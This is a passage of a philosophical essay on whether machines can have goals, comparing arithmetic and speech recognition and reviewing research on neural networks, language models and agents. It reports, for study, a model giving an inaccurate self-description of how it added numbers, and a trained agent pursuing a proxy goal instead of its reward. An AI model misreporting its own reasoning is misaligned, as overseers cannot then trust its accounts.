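
Marr also explained why a cash register adds rather than multiplies. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing. The order in which goods reach the till should not affect the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Someone who buys a thing and then returns it should end up paying nothing. Mathematically, these are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and addition satisfies all of them.

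Suppose a customer buys two things that cost 36p and 59p. The register adds 6 and 9, puts down 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. A schoolgirl who does the sum on paper follows the same algorithm with a different implementation. Her little brother counts out 36 pennies, then 59 more, and then counts the whole pile. He also gets 95, but by a different algorithm.

Theories differ over which level goals belong to. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, it belongs near the top, because only the ends a system reaches matter. Fodor places goals at the middle level, where a system stores and uses representations. Anyone who thinks wanting depends on a particular chemistry places them at the bottom.

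Marr described the top level as the one at which we ask about the goal of a computation, but by "goal" he meant its function. The function of a cash register's computation is to produce a correct bill, and it does not follow that the register wants to produce one.

### Adders and mousetraps

Addition is unusually easy to implement in different materials. *Mechanisms, Multiple Realizability, and Medium Independence*, a chapter by Piccinini, distinguishes three conditions, each stronger than the last. A property is variably realisable if different lower-level properties can realise it, as steel and aluminium can both make a corkscrew rigid. It is multiply realisable if those lower-level properties make up different mechanisms. It is medium-independent if its inputs and outputs are multiply realisable too.

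A mousetrap meets the second condition but not the third. One trap may use a spring and another a cage with a falling door, but as Piccinini points out in *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, we define mousetraps by their ability to catch mice, so a mouse has to go in whatever the mechanism. An adder, by contrast, can take its numbers as beads, voltages or holes in a card, and give its answer in any of these forms.

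Speech recognition is somewhere in between. A listener starts with vibrations in the air, but a program can start with a voltage in a telephone line, the groove of a record or a file of numbers, as long as the pattern of the sound survives. The words can come out as ink or pixels.

Some goals are like adding, in that they can be achieved in different physical media. People play chess with wooden pieces, by post and on screens, and can achieve checkmate in all three. Other goals are more like catching mice, because they require a particular physical result. An animal that wants water needs actual water, which rearranging numbers cannot provide. Most of the goals we share with other animals are of this second kind.

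This is not a problem for the argument, because mousetraps are still multiply realisable. An engineer can invent a new kind of trap, as long as it catches mice. Similarly, a robot that fetches water needs some means of finding and carrying it, but these need not be biological. Someone who thinks machines can have goals can therefore accept that many goals are not medium-independent.

Piccinini's definition is controversial. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley argues that Piccinini's theory of computation fails on either of two readings of the definition, on one of them because it includes too many things. Neal Anderson and Piccinini answered other doubters in *Why Computation is Medium Independent*. If Maley is right, we lack a good account of what makes something a computer, but a robot could still fetch water.

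### The sum and the carry

Adding and transcribing are tasks, and we judge whether a system has performed them by its output. The answer 95 is correct whether it comes from a cash register, a schoolgirl or a lucky guess. A goal is a state that explains why a system produces the output it does. Two men with different goals may walk to the station in exactly the same way, one because he wants to catch a train and the other because his doctor told him to exercise more. So we can't conclude that brains and machines can be in the same state just because they can perform the same task.

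Goals also differ from arithmetic in what counts as success. A calculator that gives 94 as the answer to 36 + 59 is wrong, whatever is happening inside it. But a dog that leaves a kitchen without any food has failed only if it wanted the food.

A goal does differ from a sum in these ways, but a better comparison is with the inner states that explain an adding machine's output. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, gives the example of carrying one. A mechanical adder does this by turning a gear, an electronic adder by sending a pulse, and the schoolgirl by writing a small 1 above the tens column. In every case, the state occurs because one column came to more than 9, and it adds one to the next column. We can explain why the answer was 95 and not 85 by saying that the machine carried the one.

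The carry is therefore a state with a causal role, and it occurs in metal, in electronic circuits and on paper. If goals are like the carry, they can occur in different materials too. But nobody thinks there is more to a carry than its role. We don't ask whether the gear has the right history or whether the pulse feels like anything. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether a goal also consists entirely in its role, and the comparison with arithmetic cannot settle that.

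It also makes the argument depend on how a system works. A calculator that looked up every sum in a table would give the right answers without carrying digits. To find out whether a brain and a machine share an inner state, we have to examine both. Researchers have begun to do this for arithmetic and speech.

### How neural networks add

A neural network can learn a way to add during training, without anyone choosing the method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a dial with 113 positions, where the count returns to zero after 112. They examined the trained network and found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles.

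An ordinary clock face shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles and combines them in accordance with a rule from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the clock face, 2 gets cos 0° = 1, 3 gets cos 30° ≈ 0.87, and 8 gets cos 180° = −1. With 113 positions, the numbers next to the right answer would score about 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore does the calculation several times, with a different angle between neighbouring numbers each time. Only the right answer scores highly every time, so it has the highest total.

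Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in the same year that a network with a slightly different design could learn another method. They named the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza. In the Pizza method, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the dial. On a clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, as does the midpoint between 8 and 6. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line joining 7 and 1, so the line identifies the answer. The method is less reliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines cross.

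The two networks do the same task in different ways, and only the Pizza method has this weakness. By Shapiro's standard, this looks like a good case of multiple realisation. But Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether the networks share a method depends on how detailed the description is, and the same is true of whether octopuses and mammals share a state of hunger.

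Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "36+59=". Some pathways in the model estimated the approximate size of the answer. Others worked out only the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

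People may also have separate ways of estimating and calculating. In 1991, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with severe brain damage who knew that 2 + 2 = 9 was wrong but could not tell that 2 + 2 = 3 was wrong. This split resembles the one in Claude, but the comparison is rough because nobody has traced a sum through a human brain in comparable detail.

These findings support the claim that adding does not depend on biology, or even on one particular method. They also weaken the inference from shared behaviour to a shared state. The schoolgirl carries the one, while the model gets the same answer without doing anything much like carrying. Similarly, a dog and a robot might both reach the food although only one of them has a state that sets food as its end. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, this difference doesn't affect whether each has the goal, but on Fodor's theory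 it does.

The model's explanation of how it adds is a reason for caution about self-reports. It gave the textbook account, presumably because the texts it learned from explain addition that way. If a model said it wanted something, that might likewise reflect what people write about wanting. People misdescribe their own reasons too, but we have other grounds for thinking they have reasons.

Another of Anthropic's findings suggests what better evidence of a goal might look like. The part of the model that responds to adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in which a journal had published its 36th volume, although the text contained no sum. The same inner state therefore did the same job in very different contexts. Similarly, a researcher looking for a goal inside a machine would want to find a state that guided many kinds of behaviour towards the same end.

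### How machines recognise speech

For several decades, most speech recognisers worked by combining separate statistical models. A typical program cut a recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second and calculated how well each slice fitted each of the basic sounds of the language. A dictionary listed the sounds in every word, and another model estimated how likely the words were to follow one another. The program then looked for the sequence of words that maximised:

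P(sound | words) × P(words)

Suppose someone says "recognise speech", which sounds rather like "wreck a nice beach". The numbers here are invented:

| Words | Fit with the sound | Probability of the words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise speech | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.0000003 |
| wreck a nice beach | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 0.00000004 |

The second phrase fits the sound slightly better, but the first is 7.5 times as likely overall because people say it more often. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's research on speech recognition, often said that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. He saw no need for a machine to copy the way people listen.

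Whisper, a neural network that OpenAI released in 2022, learned to transcribe speech from about 680,000 hours of recordings paired with text. Its encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses them to produce the text piece by piece. Whisper has no dictionary of pronunciations and no separate model of each sound.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues compared Whisper with the human brain. They recorded about 100 hours of everyday conversation, along with brain activity, from four epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons. They then fed the conversations to Whisper and tested whether its internal states could predict the brain activity. The encoder's states better predicted activity in areas involved in hearing and moving the mouth, while the decoder's states better predicted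 activity in language areas. The timing also made sense, since activity that matched the decoder came before activity that matched the encoder when the patients spoke, and after it when they listened.

Nobody trained Whisper to resemble a brain, so the match suggests that systems made of different materials can come to organise information in similar ways when they work on the same problem. This helps the argument for machine goals, because we would expect such a match if some kinds of inner state depended on the task rather than on biological tissue.

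But a match of this kind doesn't show that two systems share an ability. Whisper's states also predicted brain activity while the patients were speaking, even though Whisper only transcribes and translates speech and cannot speak itself. If a machine's internal states predicted activity in the parts of a person's brain that deal with planning, that wouldn't show that the machine had plans. We would also need to know whether the states played the same role in both. Whisper's encoder, for example, takes in a whole stretch of sound at once, including what comes after a given word, which a listener wouldn't have heard yet.

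Speech recognisers also differ in how they fail. Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that Whisper's transcripts of about 1 per cent of the recordings they tested contained entire phrases that nobody had said. This happened more often when the speakers paused for a long time. People don't usually report a sentence when they hear a pause, though both they and Whisper count as recognising speech. A comparison of an animal's goals with a machine's should therefore include what each does in unusual conditions, such as when the thing it is supposed to be looking for is absent.

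### Dretske's doubt about calculators

The first premise might be false. Dretske said in a 1985 lecture, *Machines and the Mental*, that computers do not even add. He thought that if we granted a machine any mental ability, even addition, we would have no reason to expect the barrier between minds and machines to last.

His reason was that a computer's symbols mean nothing to the computer. Dretske's belief that dogs are animals is about dogs because the sights and sounds of dogs helped to produce it. A computer could store a sentence about dogs without having had contact with a dog. We give meaning to a calculator's numerals, so on this view we do the adding, with the calculator as our instrument.

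In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser and Rapaport (2005) debate whether a calculator called Cal thinks. Larry Hauser argues that calculating is thinking and that Cal calculates, so Cal thinks. Against Dretske, he points out that someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, wrote books full of words for things she had never seen or heard, and those words meant something to her. So someone doesn't need to have perceived a thing directly to have a symbol that means it.

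Numbers make Dretske's requirement even harder to apply, because nobody can see or hear the number two. He could at most require an adder to be able to apply its numerals to things, as we do when we count. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths. Cal can count key presses, and Hauser thinks this is enough contact.

Hauser also considers the view that Cal, his pocket calculator, doesn't really calculate because it can do nothing else. Suppose a laptop called Sparky runs a program that adds in exactly the way Cal does. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can also do other things. This is persuasive about adding, but less so about goals. A desire affects behaviour by interacting with beliefs and other desires, so if a system had only one state, that state could not play the role of a desire. William Rapaport replies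 to Hauser that calculators think only in a weak and unexciting sense, and someone could likewise say that a thermostat has goals only in such a sense.

Robots can meet Dretske's requirement more easily than calculators can. A robot that searches for its charging dock has sensors that respond to the dock and wheels that take it there, so its inner states are causally connected to the dock. The course notes *Robot Intentionality III* explain that Dretske accepted Searle's point that manipulating symbols is not enough for a mind, and looked for what else was needed. He thought that even a compass has some original intentionality, because its needle indicates north whether or not anyone reads it.

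Dretske argued that an explanation of thought can't rely on somebody else's interpretation of the system, just as a recipe for candy can't list candy among the ingredients. If a calculator adds only because we read its display as numbers, its adding can't help explain thought. A robot's search for its dock is more promising, because the robot will end up at the dock however we interpret what it does. The comparison with arithmetic may therefore make machine goals look more dependent on human observers than they are.

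### Plus and quus

Kripke raised another doubt about whether calculators add. *Can Calculators Add?* (2021) explains it with a calculator that can only handle numbers below 100. We naturally say that it computes the plus function. But everything it does fits another function, quus, equally well. Quus gives the same results as plus for numbers below 100 and gives 5 otherwise. It is therefore unclear what makes the calculator an adder.

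A bigger calculator would have the same problem with larger numbers. Burgess, working from a transcript of a 1984 lecture by Kripke, invents a function called "nultiplication". It gives the ordinary product of two numbers up to some limit greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, and zero after that. No person or machine will ever do a calculation for which multiplication and nultiplication give different answers.

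Kripke argued that we can't explain what makes a machine a multiplier by saying that it *would* give the right product for any two numbers if it had enough memory and never broke down, because this assumes what we are trying to explain. A machine breaks down when it stops doing what it is supposed to do, and we can't learn from physics what anything is supposed to do. A machine that gave the answer zero to an enormous multiplication would be malfunctioning if it was a multiplier, but working perfectly if it was a nultiplier. We can settle which one an ordinary calculator is by asking what its designers intended, but we would have no designers to ask about an identical object that had fallen from the sky.

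Unlike the claim that a rock implements every automaton, this argument leaves open which function the machine computes even if the machine has a definite causal structure. We can restate it for goals. Let "quood" be food in every situation that a certain dog or any of its ancestors ever meets, and gravel in all others. The dog's history can't by itself settle whether the dog wants food or quood, since every meal that the dog and its ancestors ate was both.

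The problem is as serious for brains as for machines. Nobody designed the human brain, unless a god did, and then, as Burgess remarks, we would still need to know what the god intended. So if Kripke's argument shows that a robot has no definite goal, it shows the same about the dog and us. It is a reason to be puzzled by goals in general, but it does not support the view that only living things have them.

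Some replies would help both. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a small and natural addition to the usual account of computing a function is enough to avoid Kripke's circle. Followers of Lewis say that some distinctions are more natural than others. That would make food a better candidate than quood for what the dog wants, because quood is a gerrymandered mixture. Burgess finds this hard to believe. He also says he can't see how Kripke's argument applies to Lewis's kind of functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects and makes no use of ideal machines.

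Goals may even have a slight advantage over sums here. A simple calculator that shows the wrong answer does nothing about it. A dog that fails to open the kitchen door goes to find its owner, and it stops trying when it gets the food. The dog's behaviour gives some indication of what counts as failure for it, without reference to a designer. This doesn't distinguish food from quood, but it rules out many less contrived alternatives, such as that the dog only wanted to scratch the door.

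### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Computers can simulate almost anything, but Searle points out in *Can Computers Think?* that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us wet or a simulated fire to burn down a house. He thinks it is crazy to suppose that a simulated mind would have mental states.

But a computer that simulates a shopkeeper adding 36 and 59 really does add them. It gets 95, and a real shopkeeper can charge the customer that amount. Similarly, a program that simulates a typist taking dictation produces a transcript that someone can read. A calculation only has to produce an answer, which can take any physical form, whereas a storm has to produce water.

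Being able to model something on a computer doesn't show which kind of thing it is. Shagrir (2006) discusses the problem of saying why desktop computers and brains compute but planetary systems, stomachs and washing machines do not, even though scientists can simulate all of them. If brains, like stomachs, could be simulated but did not compute, a simulated desire might be no more a desire than simulated digestion is digestion.

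Another of Searle's examples, the flow of money in the British economy, is more complicated than the storm. A simulation of the economy doesn't pay anybody. Yet many real payments are only changes in a computer's records, and the electronic events may be exactly the same kind in both cases. A payment is real because of how the record is connected to banks and to the people who accept it. The simulated payment lacks those connections, and no special material would supply them.

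Suppose a program simulates a hungry dog in a kitchen. The simulated food cannot be eaten, just as simulated rain cannot make anything wet. This does not show that there is no goal, since a real dog can want food in a house that contains none. Now suppose an engineer uses the part of the program that controls the dog to control a robot in a real kitchen. The robot finds the food, and when someone moves the food, the robot goes after it. The program now guides real movements towards a real end. A functionalist could say either that the goal was there all along or that a goal, like money, requires the right connections to other things.

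Followers of Jonas would group hunger with Searle's storm, because a hungry animal, unlike a simulated one, is using up what it needs to go on existing. Those who think wanting requires feeling would first have to decide whether a simulated feeling is felt. Each side will classify goals by the theory it already holds, so Searle's examples are unlikely to change anyone's mind about goals in general.

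The comparisons with arithmetic and speech recognition are more useful for particular goals. A program that simulates a chess player trying to win can really beat you. Simulating a storm doesn't produce a storm, but intentions seem more like arithmetic in this respect, at least on Bratman's account. The woman who intends to go to Norway has a plan that rules out the wedding and requires her to book a ferry. If a program worked out the same consequences, kept to the plan and booked the ferry, she could use the booking. A critic could still say that the program had only carried out her intention and had none of its own, but this objection is about derived goals and doesn't depend on the difference between a simulation and the real thing.

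### Leaving out the details

Polger and Shapiro suspect that arithmetic has misled philosophers about minds. They distinguish two meanings of "abstract". In the first sense, numbers are abstract objects, and so is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape. No physical thing has an endless tape, so none is identical to a Turing machine. In the second sense, a description is abstract just because it leaves things out. We can describe a ball rolling down a slope without mentioning what the ball is made of, and nobody concludes that rolling balls are a special kind of thing independent of physics. Likewise, describing water as the stuff that fills the oceans doesn't make it multiply realisable.

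Polger and Shapiro think that Piccinini's account of neural computation relies on the second meaning. According to Piccinini, a neural computation depends on the rate at which neurons send pulses, and not on most other physical facts about the pulses. Polger and Shapiro answer that every causal process depends on only some physical properties. Two systems that compute in the same way must also be physically alike in whatever respect matters to the computation. They may therefore be a single realisation, as steel and aluminium corkscrews are.

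A successful computational model doesn't show that the brain is literally a computer. Polger and Shapiro cite the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that many such models explain why it is useful for neurons to respond as they do, for example because this avoids repeating information, but don't describe the mechanism that produces the responses. She regards the comparison of brains with computers as the latest of many analogies for the brain.

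Even Fodor's favourite example depends on materials. He used the law that bad money drives out good to show that economics can ignore what money is made of. Polger and Shapiro point out that the law was originally about coins that had worn down or that dishonest people had shaved. People spend the light coins and save the heavy ones. The law covers many currencies, but only because their physical condition affects their value.

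All this is a good reason not to conclude too quickly that two systems have the same goal just because we can describe both as pursuing food. It does not show that a machine couldn't have the goal, since a robot might still be like a dog in whatever physical respect matters for wanting food. The revised account of money also suggests how a law about goals could cover both animals and machines. Any system that moves about will run out of energy unless it stops to get more, so we might find similar conflicts between refuelling and other goals in both, which would be a physical similarity but not a biological one.

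A related argument concerns the brain's energy use. According to *The case against medium independence* (2024), a medium-independent process is never the most efficient one, because it does not make full use of the system it runs on. Brains have to use energy very efficiently, so we should expect them to exploit the peculiarities of their own tissue. As with Seth's point about mortal computation, this may prevent us from copying a person's goals onto a computer, but the computer could still have goals, just as a calculator can add without copying the biological details of how the schoolgirl does it.

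Polger and Shapiro use an example from the philosopher Marc Lange to illustrate what may be the most important difference between arithmetic and goals. A mother with 23 strawberries and three children can't share the strawberries equally without cutting any. The same would be true of 23 melons or 23 houses, because 23 does not divide evenly by 3, not because strawberries, melons and houses all realise some special kind of thing. Similarly, adding machines of every material agree with one another partly because arithmetic allows only one right answer.

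Geometry can produce a similar agreement between systems that pursue goals. A dog and a robot that both take the shortest route from the back door to the kitchen will follow the same path, because the layout of the house allows only one. But the layout doesn't explain why either is heading for the kitchen. No theorem determines what a dog or a robot will want in the way that arithmetic determines what any correct adder will answer.

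## Whether existing artificial systems have goals

To find out whether any machine has goals now, we have to apply each theory's conditions to particular systems. Three make useful test cases because they learned in different ways and can do different things:

- DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score.
- A bare language model, which is a neural network that has learned only to predict text.
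- A language-model agent, which connects a language model to a memory and to tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and updates these lists through many layers, using information from earlier tokens. It then gives every possible next token a probability. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" gets a higher probability than "banana". A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To make a chatbot such as ChatGPT, a company trains the model further so that it tends to give answers that people or other models rate highly.

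### The game player

In the game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A trained DQN usually gets the paddle to where the ball comes down. We can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to keep the ball in play, so on Dennett's view it has a goal. It also has one on Butlin's view, because it learned which moves lead to rewards later. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *AI Wellbeing* that many theories that define beliefs and desires by behaviour also apply to simple reinforcement learners.

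The behaviour is less flexible than it looks. Ken Kansky and colleagues reported in 2017 that a similar program fully trained on Breakout played much worse when they moved the paddle slightly up the screen. A person who wanted to keep the ball in play would hardly notice the change. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, suggests that we should be more willing to call a system an agent if it adapts robustly in many environments to achieve coherent goals. By that measure, a program that plays only one version of one game well is an agent only to a small degree.

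Ward also warns that a program may not adopt its reward as its goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a clear case in 2022. They trained a program to play a game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it hadn't simply broken down. It seems to have learned to head for the end of the level rather than for the coin.

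### Two tests for language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein test whether language models have inner representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of the two.

For the first test, they collect five conditions from rival theories of representation. An inner state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Its structure should mirror that of what it represents, and it should come from a selective process comparable to evolution. They argue that language models meet all five conditions.

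Othello-GPT is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a separate program that infers facts from a network's internal activity. Using that activity alone, the probe identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

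A probe's ability to read the board from the model's activity doesn't show that the model used the information. A powerful enough probe could have recovered the moves from the activity and computed the board from them. So the researchers changed the activity that seemed to represent a particular square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

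The result is good evidence that the model represents the board. But it was trained to continue lists of moves, not to win, and it shows no sign of caring who wins. In Fodor's terms, it has a candidate for the belief box but no obvious one for the desire box. A language model could likewise represent a great deal about human desires, because it has to predict what people write, without having desires itself.

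Goldstein and Levinstein think the second test is harder to pass. Slight changes in a question can greatly change a model's answer, so it is hard to see the answers as different means to one end. They say this instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires.

They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent. If you ask a chatbot for a poem on Monday and play chess with it on Tuesday, the agent playing chess wants to beat you but has no interest in poetry. The other is that the varied answers all serve some stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The second reply must specify what behaviour would count against it. If flattery, blunt criticism and a refusal can all count as attempts to please, we can't use the supposed goal to predict what the model will do next.

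There is some evidence that chatbots plan within a conversation. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had chatbots play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. A chatbot based on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had already played the responding role. Goldstein and Levinstein find such results suggestive but not decisive, and want to know whether chatbots would use the same strategies if the wording changed.

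The case that a bare language model has goals is weaker than the case for those chatbots. Like AlexNet, a bare language model fails Butlin's criterion. Its behaviour also depends heavily on the text it is continuing. An accurate model continuing a chess game will predict blunders if the players are beginners and good moves if they are grandmasters, without trying to win in either case.

Predicting the next token could be called a language model's one constant goal, but it looks more like the model's function. Once training is over, nothing corrects the model when it predicts badly, and it does nothing to make the text easier to predict.

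### An agent that planned a party

An agent built around a language model is a better candidate. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concentrate on a program by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who in 2023 created a simulated town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants. Each inhabitant starts with a short written description of its job, relationships and goals. It then goes through the following steps:

1. It records what it observes as sentences in a file called a memory stream.
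2. It uses a language model to score the memories for importance and to pick out those relevant to its situation.
3. It asks the model to draw general conclusions from them, for instance about its relationships.
4. It asks the model for a plan for the day, adds the plan to the file, and revises it if something unexpected happens.

The description of one inhabitant included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the goal.

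Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories of desire to see what each implies about her:

| Theory: to want a party is to... | Does she want one? |
|---|---|
| be disposed to act in ways that would bring one about, if your beliefs are true | Yes |
| behave in a way that others can best interpret as wanting one | Yes |
| have an inner representation of a party that guides you in the right way | Yes |
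| be in the state that plays the role of desire in common-sense psychology | Yes |
| be in the state that plays that role in a scientific theory of human psychology | Perhaps not |
| be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that there will be one | Not if she can't feel |

For the third theory, the paper uses Fodor's conditions: a desire must have a meaning, it must have effects, and the ordinary generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of it. The sentences in the agent's memory are in English, they affect what she does, and we can use them to reason about her behaviour. The paper concludes that she has a language of thought, which is English.

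Whether a sentence in a file is a desire depends on how it affects what the agent does, not on whether it begins "You desire that". List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that a mental state makes the difference to an action if two conditions hold: the agent would not have acted without the state, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. The first condition holds if the agent stops planning the party when we delete the sentence about it. The second holds if we leave the sentence in but close the café where she meets people, and she invites them in the street instead.

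We can also test whether the sentence interacts with her other states as a desire would. Suppose she learns that her best friend will be in hospital on Valentine's Day. Someone who wanted the party mainly for the friend's sake would postpone it. If she keeps handing out invitations, the sentence works more like an instruction than a desire. If she postpones the party and visits the hospital, it is much harder to say what the sentence lacks that a desire has, unless desire also requires feeling or a living body.

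The agent may also have something like an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents, which write and test software, often write a list of steps and follow it. When a step fails, they try another way. Bratman's account requires more than a list, since an agent with an intention must also rule out incompatible options and not drop the intention without good reason. An agent that abandons its list whenever it reads a distracting comment in the code does not have an intention in his sense, even though it has a written plan.

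Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons to doubt whether AI agents really have goals. The agents' goals are set by users, they start each session with no memory of the last one, and their behaviour may come from competing influences. These include the text they were first trained on, their later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request.

The first doubt is the problem of derived goals again, and where a goal came from doesn't settle whether the agent has it now. The second doubt, about memory, is also weak. A person who can't form new memories can still want lunch, and the agents in Smallville keep memories from day to day anyway. The doubt about patchwork goals is more serious. People have conflicting desires as well, but they can usually notice the conflict and try to resolve it. If a coding agent follows whichever instruction it read last, there may be no fact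 about which of two incompatible things it wants.

On the historical view, whether an agent has goals depends partly on how its model was trained. If a company rewards a model for completing long tasks, the model learns from the later results of its earlier steps, much as the maze learner did. An agent built on such a model would probably meet Butlin's criterion, but one built on a language model without this training would not, even if its memory file contained many sentences about goals.

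### The argument that language models intend nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models have the intentions that speakers have. Their argument is:

1. A speaker's words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if she has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and attitudes.
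3. So what they produce has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with examples of ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes that she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say that Sita's statement was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, although her listeners understood it differently.

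They then extend the point to all words. A sound or a mark means nothing in itself, and different communities have different conventions for using it. A "boot" is footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also be part of a car. The speaker's intention helps determine which convention applies, but she can't mean whatever she likes, because she must have some reason to expect her listeners to understand.

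To support the second premise, they argue that a model trained only on text has no information about what words refer to, so it cannot intend to refer to those things. They also think that the way models learn and process information rules out the necessary attitudes.

If the sentences a language model writes mean nothing, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for the party planner loses some of its support. The agent's first description has a meaning because a person wrote it. But the model wrote most of the later memories and plans, so on this argument they could not be desires or beliefs in Fodor's sense.

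The second premise is less secure than the first. Many current models also learn from pictures, and some control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for instance, could find a bag of crisps and pick it up when asked. Even a model that has learned only from text uses the surrounding words to distinguish the two kinds of bat, because different words are likely to follow "the bat flew out of the cave" and "the bat cracked when he hit the ball". So it has an inner state that plays part of the role of Sita's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could correctly reply that keeping two meanings apart isn't the same as intending one of them, but they would then need to say what else an intention involves and why no state of the model could supply it.

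The argument is also about a demanding kind of intention. A dog that scratches at the kitchen door wants the food but doesn't intend to refer to it. Similarly, a chess program could have the goal of checkmate even if it couldn't mean anything by the word "checkmate".

### Scoring behaviour

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure goal-directedness in 2024. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among *n* options, their score is:

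score = max over β of the average of [log π_β(*d*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *d* is the option the system takes, and the average is over its actual behaviour. π_β(*d*) is the probability we would give to that option if we assumed each option's probability was proportional to e^(β × value). When β is zero, we expect random choices. As β rises, we expect the system to take the best option more reliably. The score uses the β that best predicts the system's behaviour. If the system makes several choices, the score adds up the terms for each choice.

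Suppose a mouse comes to a junction with cheese on the left and nothing on the right. With logarithms to base 2, its score depends on how often it turns left:

| Turns left | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 1.00 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 |
| 75% of the time | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |

For the second row, the best prediction gives turning left a probability of 0.9. The score is then 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.53. At a junction with four paths, a mouse that always took the only path to the cheese would score 2, because a random mouse would take that path less often.

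Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures give odd results. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good and the score is zero, even if the mouse is searching hard. If two mice are competing for the cheese, one may move away from it to mislead the other, and an observer would have to work out what each mouse thinks the other will do. The score also depends on how we describe the goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the same shots can fit both descriptions.

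The first two objections show that a low score doesn't rule out a goal. The third is that one piece of behaviour can serve several ends, though further tests can often separate them. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure depends on the observer's model of the agent. That doesn't follow, since a measurement of length depends on our choice of unit, yet a table still has a length. They would need to show that equally good models differ in what they predict the agent would do, not just in how they describe it.

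A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving language models tasks with simulated blocks, some of which required gathering information, thinking hard or carrying out a plan. They first tested each model on the separate skills to predict how well it could do on the whole task, then looked at how much of that ability it used.

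Suppose, for illustration, that random choices would produce a tower 4 units high and that a model is able to build one 10 units high. If it builds one 8 units high, it has achieved 4 of the 6 extra units it could have added, or about 67 per cent. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. A model's results were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate it made only a moderate difference.

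These tests are useful because a capable model can do well on a task while making little effort. But they measured how thoroughly the models pursued a goal the researchers had assigned, not whether the models had goals of their own. More recent models, which developers have trained much more heavily on long tasks, might do better.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences that nobody had assigned. In a 2025 study, they repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, and tested whether the answers fitted a single scale of value. On their model, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

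P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

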